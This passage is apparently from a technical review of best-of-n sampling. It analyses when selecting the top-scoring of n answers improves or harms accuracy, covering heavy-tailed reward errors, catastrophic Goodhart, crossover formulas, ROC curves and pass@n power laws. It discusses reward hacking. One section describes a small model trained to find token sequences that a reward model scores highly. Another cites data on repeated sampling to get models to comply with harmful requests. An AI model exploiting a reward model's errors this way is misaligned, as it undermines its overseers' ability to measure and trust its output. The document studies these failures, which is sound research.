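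Gui and colleagues' theorem covers all three cases with one number, λ, the rate at which the logarithm of the error density falls far out in the tail. For binary quality, the log-odds of a correct answer at extreme scores approach the original log-odds plus λ. This rate is infinite for a normal error, 1/b for a Laplace error of scale b, and zero for a heavy-tailed error. The height of the Laplace plateau therefore depends on b. In the example, it would be 76% for b = 0.5 and 41% for b = 2. When quality takes more than two values, the limit is the average quality after weighting each level r by e^(λr).

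They also identify exactly which independent errors are safe for every distribution of quality. If the logarithm of the error density never bends upward, as with normal and Laplace errors, V never falls. If it bends upward anywhere, Q falls somewhere for some mix of two quality levels. Even a small share of heavy-tailed errors changes the limit. If one error in a million comes from a power law and the rest are normal, the power-law errors eventually produce all the highest scores. Making them rarer only delays the return to average quality.

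### The 162 simulated cases

Gui and colleagues checked the theory by simulating 162 cases, covering every combination of three distributions of quality, nine kinds of error and six correlations between score and quality (from 0.5 to 0.95). The errors were normal, Laplace, Student-t with six tail indices, or proportional in size to quality. For each case they drew 20,000 sets of 512 answers. They judged downturns as in their mathematics experiments, here comparing the peak with n = 512.

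| Distribution of quality | Downturn | Plateau or unclear | Still rising at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24 | 10 | 20 |
| Binary, half correct | 28 | 19 | 7 |
| Normal | 17 | 6 | 31 |

The uniform case is the main test because its quality is bounded, as the theorem requires. All 24 downturns came from Student-t errors with tail indices of 2.5, 3, 4 and 6, at every correlation. Normal and Laplace errors never produced a downturn. Student-t errors with an index of 30 also gave rising curves, although in theory these must eventually fall. The advantage over random choice shrinks roughly like n^(−1/ν), where ν is the tail index. At n = 512 this factor is 0.08 for an index of 2.5 but still 0.81 for an index of 30, so a tail can be heavy by definition and still do no visible harm at any n that a user would try.

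A better reward model delayed the downturn but did not prevent it. With an index of 2.5, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32. The drop after the peak shrank from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality.

These simulations confirm the mathematics on artificial data built largely to satisfy its assumptions. Real reward models may not satisfy them, and Gui and colleagues rarely found clear downturns in their tests on real answers.

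### Catastrophic Goodhart and the distance from the base model

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) made a similar argument earlier about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to earn high scores from a reward model. Developers usually add a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability before, averaged over the trained model's answers. The penalty is supposed to keep the model close to answers that the reward model can score reliably.

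Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail if scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original scores follow a Pareto distribution with index 2 and minimum 1. The average score is then 2, and one answer in 100 million scores above 10,000. If training raises the frequency of such answers to one in a thousand, the average score rises to about 22. The KL divergence is only about 0.01, because 99.9% of the output hasn't changed. With normally distributed scores, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.15 standard deviations. A higher threshold can make the divergence as small as one likes while keeping the gain in score. If the extreme scores come from error, true quality stays about the same. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

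Best-of-n can't make this move cheaply, because it raises the probability of any answer at most n-fold. The Pareto example needs a 100,000-fold increase. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model also follows from the density nu^(n−1). If no answers tie, it is

∫₀¹ n u^(n−1) ln(n u^(n−1)) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

and ties can only make it smaller. This is 0.64 at n = 4, 3.17 at n = 64 and 4.55 at n = 256, whatever the reward model. Each doubling of n adds about 0.69 once n is large.

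In the preprint *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that best-of-n doesn't show severe catastrophic Goodhart behavior. Their theorem bounds the expected proxy score, not true quality, so it doesn't rule out the return to average quality. They assume that the chance of a score beyond t is at most 2e^(−(t/K)^θ) for some constants K and θ, and show that the expected score of the selected answer then grows no faster than about (ln n)^(1/θ). A value of θ below 1 allows a heavy tail, but no value allows a power law, under which the highest score grows much faster.

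Both results can hold at once. Suppose the error in the 30% example is positive and exceeds t with probability e^(−√t), which is heavy-tailed with θ = 1/2. About one answer in a thousand then scores above 48, and one in a million above 191. Zhang and colleagues' bound covers this slow growth of the score. But an answer that scores 48 is correct only 32% of the time, and one that scores 191 only 31%. Their theorem rules out very large increases in the score at a small divergence, but it doesn't establish whether the answers improve.

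### When the size of the error depends on quality

The independence premise is the easiest to doubt, because a reward model may well misjudge bad answers by more than good ones. Suppose errors are normal, with standard deviation 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, and 30% of answers are correct as before. Correct answers still score one point higher on average, but an answer that scores above 3.5 is less likely to be correct than one picked at random. Accuracy rises from 30% to 43% at n = 4, then falls to 41% at n = 16, about 30% at n = 64 and 19% at n = 256. It approaches zero as n grows, whereas in the heavy-tailed case it falls back only to 30%.

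Spread matters more than average at extreme scores. The logarithm of a normal density falls with the square of the distance from the mean divided by twice the variance, so the group with the larger variance always dominates at high enough scores. Gui and colleagues prove that with normal errors, best-of-n converges to whichever quality level has the most variable error as n grows, so accuracy tends to 100% if correct answers have the larger spread.

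They ran 12 further simulations of this kind. In the six where errors grew with quality, every curve was still rising at n = 512. In the six where errors shrank with quality, four curves turned down, with peaks between n = 4 and n = 32. The one that fell furthest ended below random choice. In one of these four cases, the score still ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so a score can rank answers well on average and still fail among the highest-scoring ones.

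Kwa and colleagues give another example of dependence, in which quality is normal with mean 0. Answers with quality between −1 and 1 get a normal error with variance 4, and all others get no error. If the errors were normal and independent of quality, average quality would rise without bound as the score threshold rose, but here it approaches a finite limit. Kwa and colleagues give that limit as 0, although a direct calculation gives 1, because among the answers with errors, the best ones need a slightly smaller error to reach a high score. Either value supports their point that light-tailed errors with an average of zero aren't enough to make quality rise without bound.

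*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reported that optimizing against reward models eventually lowers quality. Independent light-tailed errors should not cause such a fall, yet the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. They think that high-error answers probably have features that people dislike, which would make error and quality dependent. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

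Best-of-n can fail even when the score has no random error. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2025) study a model whose guesses at a number are normally distributed. A judge scores each guess as minus its squared distance from the judge's own target, so the score can't exceed zero and has no heavy upper tail.

Suppose the true value is 1, guesses have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the judge's target is 3. A single guess has an expected squared error of 2. Picking the best-scoring of 5 guesses lowers this to about 0.47, because selection moves the average result from 0 toward 1. As n grows further, the result moves past 1 toward 3, and the expected squared error returns to about 2 at n = 64 and approaches 4. If the judge's target were the true value, the error would fall approximately as 8.5/n² for large n.

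Halder and Pehlevan also give a formula for the best n, but it applies to a softer rule that picks each guess with probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is a temperature. Let s² be the variance of the guesses, a their mean minus the true value, and b their mean minus the judge's target. Define

t = T/(2s²) and t* = 3(s² + 2ab + b²)/(s² + 2ab).

When T is much larger than s², both brackets are positive, and t is below t*, the best n is about (4/3) × t*/(t* − t). Above t*, more samples always help. Moving the judge's target far enough from the guesses raises t*, so a finite best n exists over a wider range of temperatures.

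In a small check, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered GSM8K questions, and a general-purpose language model with a simple prompt judged the answers. With this judge and the softer rule at a fixed temperature, the error was lowest at a finite n. With a reward model trained to check mathematical reasoning, strict best-of-n lowered the error almost steadily as n grew.

### How heavy the tails of reward models are

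Kwa and colleagues tested the heavy-tail premise on two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant. They scored random token strings and, for a more realistic sample, 16,000 short texts that Llama 7B-chat had written from random five-token openings. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator.

The small model's scores on random strings looked roughly normal, as did Starling's on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

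Sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so they also searched for them directly with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method that repeatedly changes tokens to raise a text's score. The best text scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own output. It was so improbable under Llama that a model producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama. That would raise the average score by only about 0.02, so this search found no way to get enormous scores with a small KL divergence.

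The evidence is only suggestive for best-of-n. Kwa and colleagues measured scores rather than errors, and light-tailed scores make light-tailed errors likely but not certain. They also pooled texts with different openings, whereas best-of-n compares answers to one prompt. Finally, a sample of 16,000 texts can easily miss a fault that affects one in 100,000.

Later work also suggests that rewards for ordinary answers are light-tailed. Li, Qian and Mou's fits for partial solutions to mathematics problems, described in the previous section, were close to normal in the upper tail, and Zhang and colleagues describe widely used open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts.

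In one deliberate attack, by contrast, the scores had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model, with a KL penalty, to find token sequences that a Skywork reward model would score highly. As training went on, the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. A language model without this training would rarely write such sequences, so the tail of a reward model's scores depends on where the answers come from as well as on the reward model.

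### Rescaling the scores

A more basic problem with judging best-of-n by the tail of its scores is that best-of-n uses only their ranking. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves every selection unchanged, but it can turn a light tail into a heavy one or a heavy tail into a bounded one.

In the 30% example with normal errors, replacing each score s with e^s gives the scores a heavy tail. Accuracy still rises to 82% at n = 64 and 99% at a million, because best-of-n returns exactly the same answers. In the Student-t example, the transformation 1/(1 + e^(−s)) maps every score to a value between 0 and 1, so the scores no longer have a heavy tail by any definition, but accuracy still falls back toward 30%.

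Unlike best-of-n, training depends on the size of rewards as well as their ranking. Zhang and colleagues raised the absolute value of each reward to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which preserves the ranking but makes the tail much heavier. When they trained with a KL penalty on these transformed rewards, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Kwa and colleagues suggest transforming heavy-tailed rewards into light-tailed ones where the true goal allows it. This can help training, but if the transformation is strictly increasing, best-of-n still selects the same answer.

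Clipping is an exception because it creates ties. If the scores in the Student-t example were capped at 2.3, the top 8% of answers would share the highest score. Best-of-n would then choose among them at random, and accuracy would level off at about 54% instead of falling.

The same issue affects a diagnostic from Gui and colleagues, who recommend plotting the logarithm of the share of low-quality answers that score above each level and reading λ from the slope of the tail. This works only if score equals quality plus independent error on the scale the reward model uses. Exponentiating the scores would change the slope without changing which answers best-of-n selects.

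For binary quality, they also derive a measure that stays the same under any increasing transformation of the scores. Let Λ(s) be the density of score s among correct answers divided by its density among wrong answers. The odds that an answer with score s is correct are the overall odds multiplied by Λ(s). An increasing transformation multiplies both densities at a given answer by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. As n grows, accuracy tends to 100% if Λ grows without limit at the top of the scores, to the average accuracy of all answers if Λ approaches 1, and to zero if Λ approaches zero. Estimating Λ requires labeled answers, because the scores alone can't be used to tell which of the top answers are correct.

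## Correct and incorrect answers competing for the highest score

Best-of-n returns a correct answer exactly when the highest score among correct answers exceeds the highest among incorrect ones. Yano and colleagues base their account of verifiable tasks on this comparison. If the language model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, then n samples contain about np correct answers and n(1 − p) incorrect ones. The highest score in each group rises with n, at a rate that depends on the upper tail of that group's score distribution.

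*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) writes G_c and G_w for the score distributions of correct and wrong answers, and H = pG_c + (1 − p)G_w for all scores together. An answer with score s wins if the other n − 1 answers all score lower, so the accuracy of best-of-n is

np ∫ H(s)^(n−1) dG_c(s).

Yano and colleagues approximate this contest with extreme value theory, which shows how accuracy behaves as n grows.

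### The four phases

Let θ be the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one. Best-of-2 is right if both answers are correct, which has probability p², or if exactly one is correct and it outscores the other, which has probability 2p(1 − p)θ. Subtracting p, the accuracy of a single sample, leaves a gain of

p(1 − p)(2θ − 1).

The second sample therefore helps if θ is above one half and hurts if θ is below one half. The share of correct answers changes the size of this effect but not its direction.

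As n goes to infinity, the highest score comes from the group whose upper tail falls more slowly, whatever θ is. Gui and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the density ratio Λ. For a broad family of tails, they also give an order of precedence: tail shape, then spread, then mean. Suppose correct scores are normal with a standard deviation of 10 and incorrect scores are exponential with mean 1. In the limit, an incorrect answer has the highest score, but this takes roughly e²⁰⁰ samples, so the limit has no bearing on real use.

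Combining the first step with the limit gives the four phases. The last column shows how often the means and spreads in Yano and colleagues' data met each condition, not how often accuracy followed the curve.

| Second sample | Limit of accuracy | Curve | Correct scores, if both groups are normal | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 100% | Steady improvement | Higher mean, wider spread | 18% |
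| Hurts | 100% | Fall, then recovery | Lower mean, wider spread | 1% |
| Helps | 0% | Rise, then fall | Higher mean, narrower spread | 71% |
| Hurts | 0% | Steady decline | Lower mean, narrower spread | 10% |

If the spreads are equal, the highest score in the limit comes from the group with the higher mean. For two normal distributions, ln Λ is a quadratic function of the score, so the calibration curve changes direction at most once. Accuracy can't change direction more often than the calibration curve, so these four curves are the only possible ones (apart from identical distributions, which give a flat line). Other distributions can produce extra changes of direction between the first step and the limit, so checking only those two would miss them.

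With the heavy-tailed errors of the previous section, accuracy routinely settles strictly between zero and 100%. Yano and colleagues expect this to be rare because normally distributed scores produce it only when correct and incorrect answers have identical distributions. In the Student-t example, the correct scores are the incorrect scores shifted up by one point, so the highest scores of the two groups grow at the same rate and accuracy returns to 30%. Accuracy would fall to zero only if the tail of the incorrect scores fell more slowly than that of the correct scores.

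### The crossover formula

A downturn with normal scores requires correct answers to have the higher mean (μc > μw) and incorrect ones the larger standard deviation (σw > σc). The highest of n normal draws lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. Yano and colleagues set the two highest scores equal,

μc + σc√(2 ln n) = μw + σw√(2 ln n),

and solve for n:

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

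With a mean gap of 1, n* is about 23 if the spread gap is 0.4 and about 268,000 if it is 0.2. The incorrect answers start one point behind and gain 0.4 or 0.2 points for each standard deviation the highest score climbs, so they catch up after 2.5 or 5 standard deviations. The number of samples needed to climb z standard deviations grows like e^(z²/2), so doubling z quadruples the exponent and raises n* to its fourth power.

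Yano and colleagues say that n* marks the point where the incorrect answers catch up, rather than the exact peak of accuracy. They report that it lined up well with the peaks of simulated curves. The exact formula shows that this match can't hold in general. Suppose half the answers are correct, with scores that have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the incorrect answers' scores have mean 0.

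| n | Accuracy, incorrect s.d. 1.4 (n* ≈ 23) | Accuracy, incorrect s.d. 1.2 (n* ≈ 268,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 67% | 74% |
| 100 | 56% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 72% |
| 268,000 | 4% | 62% |

With the larger spread gap, accuracy peaks near n = 8, about a third of n*. With the smaller gap, it peaks around n = 100, less than 1/2,000 of n*. Accuracy peaks before n* because it starts to fall roughly when the winning score is high enough that a further increase makes the answer less likely to be correct. This happens at a score of about 2.0 with the larger gap and 3.3 with the smaller one, whereas the formula has the highest correct and incorrect scores becoming equal only at 3.5 and 6. With the smaller gap, a user who treated n* (268,000) as the optimum would draw far more samples than needed and lose 16 points of accuracy.

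The formula also leaves out the share of correct answers, p. Yano and colleagues give a version that includes it, replacing n with np on the correct side and n(1 − p) on the incorrect side. With a spread gap of 0.2, this version puts the crossover at about 537,000 samples when half the answers are correct and about 2,600 when 30% are. At 10% there is no crossover, because incorrect answers are so much more numerous that their typical maximum is higher at every n. Even then, drawing more samples at first raises accuracy well above 10%.

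Even the version with shares is rough, because √(2 ln n) overstates the typical maximum. Using exact normal quantiles moves the crossover from 537,000 to about 7 million for equal shares and a spread gap of 0.2.

### How fast accuracy approaches 100%

When the scores of correct answers have the slower-falling tail, accuracy approaches 100% as n grows, but usually much more slowly than pass@n does. A perfect selector's failure rate on a single problem falls exponentially with n. If each sample has a 10% chance of being correct, every 22 extra samples cut that failure rate tenfold.

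When scores are normally distributed and correct answers have the wider spread, Yano and colleagues show that the failure rate falls roughly as a power of n. Their main text gives the exponent as 2(r − 1), where r = σc/σw. An appendix that avoids the extreme value approximation gives r² − 1 instead, and they acknowledge the difference.

A short calculation confirms the appendix's exponent. The highest correct score is about σc√(2 ln n) above the mean, which is r√(2 ln n) standard deviations of the incorrect scores. Each incorrect answer scores that high with probability about n^(−r²), and there are about n of them, so the chance that at least one does is about n^(1−r²). The main text's exponent is too small because the Gumbel limit approximates the incorrect tail as exponential near its typical maximum, while a normal tail falls faster.

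At r = 1.1 the two exponents are 0.20 and 0.21, which would be hard to distinguish in a simulation, but at r = 2 they are 2 and 3. Yano and colleagues found that simulated accuracy followed the main text's formula well. However, a good fit at moderate n is weak evidence about the exponent, because the formula also contains slowly varying factors that have a large effect in that range.

If the spreads are equal, the exponent is zero and only the mean gap lowers the failure rate, which shrinks roughly like e^(−d√(2 ln n)), where d is the mean gap in standard deviations. Gui and colleagues separately derive the same rate, which is slower than any power of n. With d = 1, cutting the failure rate tenfold from its level at n = 100 requires raising n to about 1.5 million. With r = 1.5, a tenfold cut requires only about six times as many samples, ignoring the slowly varying factors.

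The failure rate also falls as a power of n when the scores have power-law tails. If correct scores have tail index νc and incorrect scores have a larger index νw, the rate falls like n^(−(νw/νc − 1)). With νc = 2 and νw = 4, it is proportional to 1/n.

### Scores of correct and incorrect answers in practice

To test the theory, Yano and colleagues used existing pools of 10,000 answers, one pool for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics), MiniF2F (formal proofs) and CodeContests (programming). Six reward models scored every answer: four from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and RAMO-Llama3.1-8B. For each n, the researchers drew n answers from each pool 1,000 times and averaged the accuracy of the highest-scoring answer.

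They report means and variances for six reward models on three combinations of problem set and language model, giving 18 cases. Correct answers had the higher mean in all 18, and incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16. Both exceptions involved Skywork's Qwen3-4B reward model on MATH. We can put these figures into the crossover formula if we treat each case as one typical problem.

| Problems and language model | Reward model | Means (correct, incorrect) | Standard deviations | n* |
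|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | RAMO | −2.1, −3.2 | 1.4, 2.1 | 4 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | RAMO | −2.8, −4.0 | 0.7, 1.2 | 22 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 4.2, 1.1 | 1.4, 2.3 | 280 |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | Skywork Qwen3-8B | 8.3, 4.7 | 2.7, 3.5 | 25,000 |
| MATH, Pythia-12B | Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | −0.9, −4.2 | 3.1, 3.3 | Above 10²⁰ |

The ordering makes sense, since RAMO has very low crossovers and Yano and colleagues found that reward hacking was particularly common with it. But the individual values are not very reliable. In the fourth row, rounding in the published means and variances could put n* anywhere from under 3,000 to about 600,000.

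Measured accuracy holds up better than the table of phases suggests. The incorrect answers have the wider spread in 80% of cases, and if scores were normal, accuracy in those cases would eventually fall to zero. Average accuracy was still rising at n = 8,192 for all four reward models in the table below. The lower rows of that table cover only the cases in which Yano and colleagues identified reward hacking.

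| Reward model | Cases | n = 32 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | All | 32.6% | 34.3% | 35.5% | 36.6% | 37.3% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | All | 33.1% | 34.7% | 36.1% | 37.1% | 37.5% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | All | 33.5% | 35.4% | 37.3% | 38.7% | 39.5% |
| Allen Institute 8B | All | 31.5% | 32.5% | 33.4% | 34.0% | 34.3% |
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | Hacking | 15.8% | 16.1% | 15.8% | 13.3% | 3.7% |
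| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Hacking | 25.2% | 25.7% | 26.1% | 25.0% | 17.9% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | Hacking | 15.7% | 16.0% | 16.1% | 14.2% | 4.9% |
| Allen Institute 8B | Hacking | 19.0% | 18.6% | 17.4% | 14.7% | 5.7% |

The hacking rows show three shallow peaks followed by steep falls, which appear to support the theory strongly, but the fall from 2,048 to 8,192 answers should be interpreted cautiously. A set of 8,192 different answers from a pool of 10,000 has an 82% chance of including the pool's top-scoring answer, so accuracy at that size depends mostly on whether each problem's top-scoring answer is correct. If Yano and colleagues identified the hacking cases by the shape of these same curves, they partly selected problems whose top-scoring answer was wrong, and accuracy would fall at the end even if the scores of incorrect answers did not have a heavier tail.

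### Are the scores normal?

Accuracy may keep rising partly because many crossovers lie beyond 8,192. Another reason is that variance is a poor measure of the upper tail. Yano and colleagues fitted nine families of distributions to the scores on MATH with Pythia-12B and applied the Anderson–Darling test, which compares a sample with a fitted distribution and gives extra weight to both ends. With Skywork's Qwen3-1.7B model, the normal distribution passed in 45% of cases for correct answers and 23% for incorrect ones. With the 8B model, it passed in 41% and 9%. The skew-normal distribution, which allows one tail to be longer, passed more often, in 65% and 43% of cases for the smaller model and 56% and 41% for the larger.

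Yano and colleagues conclude that the distributions covered by their theory describe real scores reasonably well. This conclusion is fair for the general theory of competing tails, but it gives much less support to the normal crossover formula, especially because the normal distribution fits worst for the scores of incorrect answers, and the upper tail of those scores determines whether accuracy starts to fall.

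Comparing variances can mislead in either direction when scores are skewed. On GSM8K with Llama-3-8B, the Allen Institute model's scores had a variance of 1.3 for incorrect answers and 0.37 for correct ones. But the incorrect scores had a skewness of −1.2, so much of their extra spread came from very low scores, which don't help an answer get the highest score. On MATH with Pythia-12B, Skywork's 8B model gave the two groups almost equal variances (19 and 20), which would put the crossover beyond any practical n. But the incorrect scores were skewed toward high values (0.3) and the correct ones toward low values (−0.2), so incorrect answers may catch up much earlier than the formula predicts.

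The crossover formula does not work for bounded scores. *UniScale* (2026), which covers choosing between models and sampling budgets, reports verifier scores for 105,840 answers to 210 questions. Correct answers averaged 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.18, and incorrect ones averaged 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.29. With these numbers, the formula gives n* of about 28 at a score of 1.36, which is impossible because the scale ends at 1. On such a scale, the group more likely to produce the highest score is the one with more answers near the maximum. *UniScale* reports that correct answers cluster there while incorrect ones are spread out. The wider spread of incorrect scores is mostly toward lower values.

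### Independence and unlike problems

Yano and colleagues assume that the n answers are independent draws. Separate samples from the same language model, with the same prompt and settings, are independent even if many of them repeat one mistake and give the score distribution several peaks. The assumption fails in methods where later answers build on earlier ones.

Dependence is a bigger problem for attempts to shrink both spreads by scoring each answer several times and averaging the results. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* points out that repeated verifier calls on the same answer are not independent. Averaging does not remove an error that the verifier makes every time it reads a particular answer.

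The theory describes one problem at a time, whereas published curves average over many. If accuracy tends to 100% on half the problems and to zero on the other half, the average settles at 50%, although no single problem has a plateau. Averaging also hides how quickly accuracy changes on each problem. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, a perfect selector fails on an average of 1/(n + 1) of them. The failure rate on each problem falls exponentially, but at any n some problems are still too hard. An average curve that follows a power law is therefore not evidence that the selector is imperfect. Gui and colleagues recommend separate curves for each prompt or group of prompts when the averaged calibration curve has more than one peak.

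### When a heavy tail is harmless

A heavy tail in the scores does no harm if it comes from the correct answers. Suppose half the answers to a prompt have Pareto scores with index 2 and a minimum of 1, and the other half have standard normal scores, so the combined distribution has a heavy tail. Best-of-64 is right more than 99% of the time if the Pareto half are the correct answers, and less than 1% of the time if they are the incorrect ones. The scores have the same distribution in both cases, so no statistic calculated from the scores alone can distinguish them.

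This limits what Hsu and colleagues can learn from their Hill estimate, which uses the top scores of all candidates without separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Their method selects more cautiously when the tail is "heavy", by which they mean that many answers score near the ceiling. Correct answers clustered near 1, as in the *UniScale* data, would push the estimate toward "heavy" even though picking the highest-scoring answer is a good idea in that case.

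Gui and colleagues tested whether a related measure, the spread of the upper scores, could predict where a limit on n would improve accuracy, using 65 combinations of task and reward model. Its area under the ROC curve, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.355, with a 95% interval from 0.133 to 0.589. How often the reward model ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one was a much better predictor, with an area of 0.972.

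## Measured curves on tasks with checkable answers

On verifiable tasks, accuracy often levels off long before pass@n does. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured this gap in *Large Language Monkeys* with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its 70-billion-parameter version. They drew 10,000 answers to each of 128 MATH problems and 128 GSM8K problems, then compared three ways of picking a final answer: majority voting, which picks the most common answer; best-of-n, which picks the answer that the reward model ArmoRM scores highest; and a vote weighted by ArmoRM's scores.

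With the 8B model on MATH, pass@n rose from 82.9% at n = 100 to 98.44% at n = 10,000. Over the same range, the largest gain among the three selection methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. On 128 problems, that gain means solving about one more problem, while a perfect selector would solve 20 more.

Brown and colleagues put the start of the plateau at "several hundred samples" in their abstract, at around 100 in the main text, and below 100 in a figure caption. A flat curve has no sharp starting point. With only 128 problems, the margin of error is roughly 8.7 points. Their error bars show only the variation between random subsets of the answers and leave out the uncertainty from having so few problems. A slow rise of a few points on a larger test set would be compatible with these results.

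Majority voting levels off because it settles on the model's most common final answer, which a few rare correct answers can't change. Best-of-n could in principle pick out a rare correct answer. Brown and colleagues checked whether a selector would have anything to detect by reading 105 of the 8B model's correct GSM8K solutions, and they judged the reasoning sound in 96. The reward model was therefore probably a large part of the problem. Later results support this. The newer reward models that Yano and colleagues tested were still raising average accuracy at n = 8,192, although on a different mix of problems and language models.

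Brown and colleagues count every gain in pass@n as a gain in performance when software can check the answers. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and feature requests for software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. But the same tests selected and graded the solutions, so a user would need equally good tests to get this result. For 11.3% of the issues, the tests also gave inconsistent results on the same solution. On CodeContests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

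### The power law over problems

For most tasks, Brown and colleagues found that pass@n averaged over problems roughly follows

−ln(pass@n) ≈ a n^(−b)

for some positive constants a and b. When pass@n is close to 1, the left side is almost equal to the failure rate, so the failure rate falls as a power of n. This is puzzling because the failure rate on any single problem falls exponentially.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, trace the power law to very hard problems. Let p be the chance that one attempt solves a problem. If the density of p across problems behaves like C p^(b−1) near zero, then −ln(pass@n) approaches C Γ(b) n^(−b), where Γ is the gamma function. They also prove the converse under mild conditions, that an average curve following a power law implies this density near zero.

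If the density of p is 0.5/√p between 0 and 1, then b = 0.5 and the average success rate is one third. The average failure rate is 8.8% at n = 100 and 0.89% at n = 10,000, so a hundredfold increase in samples cuts the failure rate only tenfold. If every problem had a success rate of one third, the failure rate at n = 100 would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. The evenly spread success rates in the previous section correspond to b = 1.

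Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed the pattern on 128 MATH problems using seven Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The failure rate fell exponentially on each problem, while the average followed a power law. They found the same pattern in data on repeated attempts to get models to comply with harmful requests, except with Llama 3 8B. For that model, every request succeeded within the sampling budget. That left no group of nearly impossible requests, and the average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

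They call this distribution of success rates heavy-tailed, but the tail describes how success rates vary across problems, not how scores vary across answers to one prompt. Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so the quantity with a heavy tail in the usual sense is 1/p, the average number of attempts needed to solve a problem with success rate p. Its tail index is b. The tail would be the same with a perfect selector, so it can't explain why best-of-n falls short of pass@n.

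The distribution of p helps to forecast pass@n. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the number of successes on each problem and use the fit to calculate pass@n at larger n. On synthetic data, the relative error in their estimate of the exponent b was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line to the pass@n curve. Forecasting the accuracy of the selected answer also requires knowing how well the selector separates correct answers from wrong ones.

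### How the ROC curve fixes accuracy

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this separation at every possible score threshold. It plots T, the share of correct answers that score above the threshold, against F, the share of wrong answers that do. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that for a single question, the ROC curve and the success rate p determine the accuracy of best-of-n at every n. The formula is

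1 − (1 − p) n ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(n−1) dF, where ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)).

This is the previous section's accuracy formula, rewritten to subtract the chance that a wrong answer wins. ψ(F) is the chance that a random answer scores below the threshold.

Different parts of the curve matter at different n. The gain from the second sample depends on the ROC curve only through the area under it, which equals θ, the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. As n grows, only the slope at the origin, T′(0), matters, and accuracy approaches

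p T′(0) / (p T′(0) + 1 − p).

This slope equals the density ratio Λ at the highest scores. If some share of correct answers outscores every wrong answer, the limit is 100%.

Two verifiers can therefore give the same accuracy at n = 2 and very different accuracy at large n. Suppose 30% of answers are correct. One verifier has the ROC curve T = 1.5F until T reaches 1, and the other has T = √F. The area under both curves is two thirds.

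| n | Accuracy with T = 1.5F | Accuracy with T = √F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 37% | 37% |
| 4 | 39% | 46% |
| 16 | 39% | 67% |
| 64 | 39% | 85% |
| 256 | 39% | 95% |

Neither verifier causes a downturn, because both ROC curves are concave (their slope never increases from left to right), and Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-n accuracy can't fall when the ROC curve is concave. But concavity gives no useful upper limit on future gains. For any accuracy measured up to some n, there is a concave ROC curve that fits the measurements arbitrarily closely and still leads to 100% accuracy as n grows.

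They tested the formula on individual GSM8K questions by scoring 1,000 answers to each. The predictions closely matched the simulated best-of-n accuracy, but the test used the same answers to estimate the ROC curve and to run the simulation, so the match mainly confirms the algebra. On one question, with Qwen3-1.7B writing the answers, several verifiers gave almost identical accuracy up to n = 3 and then diverged. On the full GSM8K test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B also did equally well as verifiers with few samples, and a gap opened as n grew.

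Dorner and colleagues also compared best-of-n with rejection sampling. Here the term has a narrower meaning than in the first section, which is drawing answers one at a time and returning the first whose score passes a threshold. If the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of samples, and both methods have the same limit. On GSM8K and MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, rejection sampling did better at small budgets and the gap closed at larger ones. They drew at most 25 answers per question for rejection sampling and gave 90% confidence intervals for both methods.

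### Stronger verifiers

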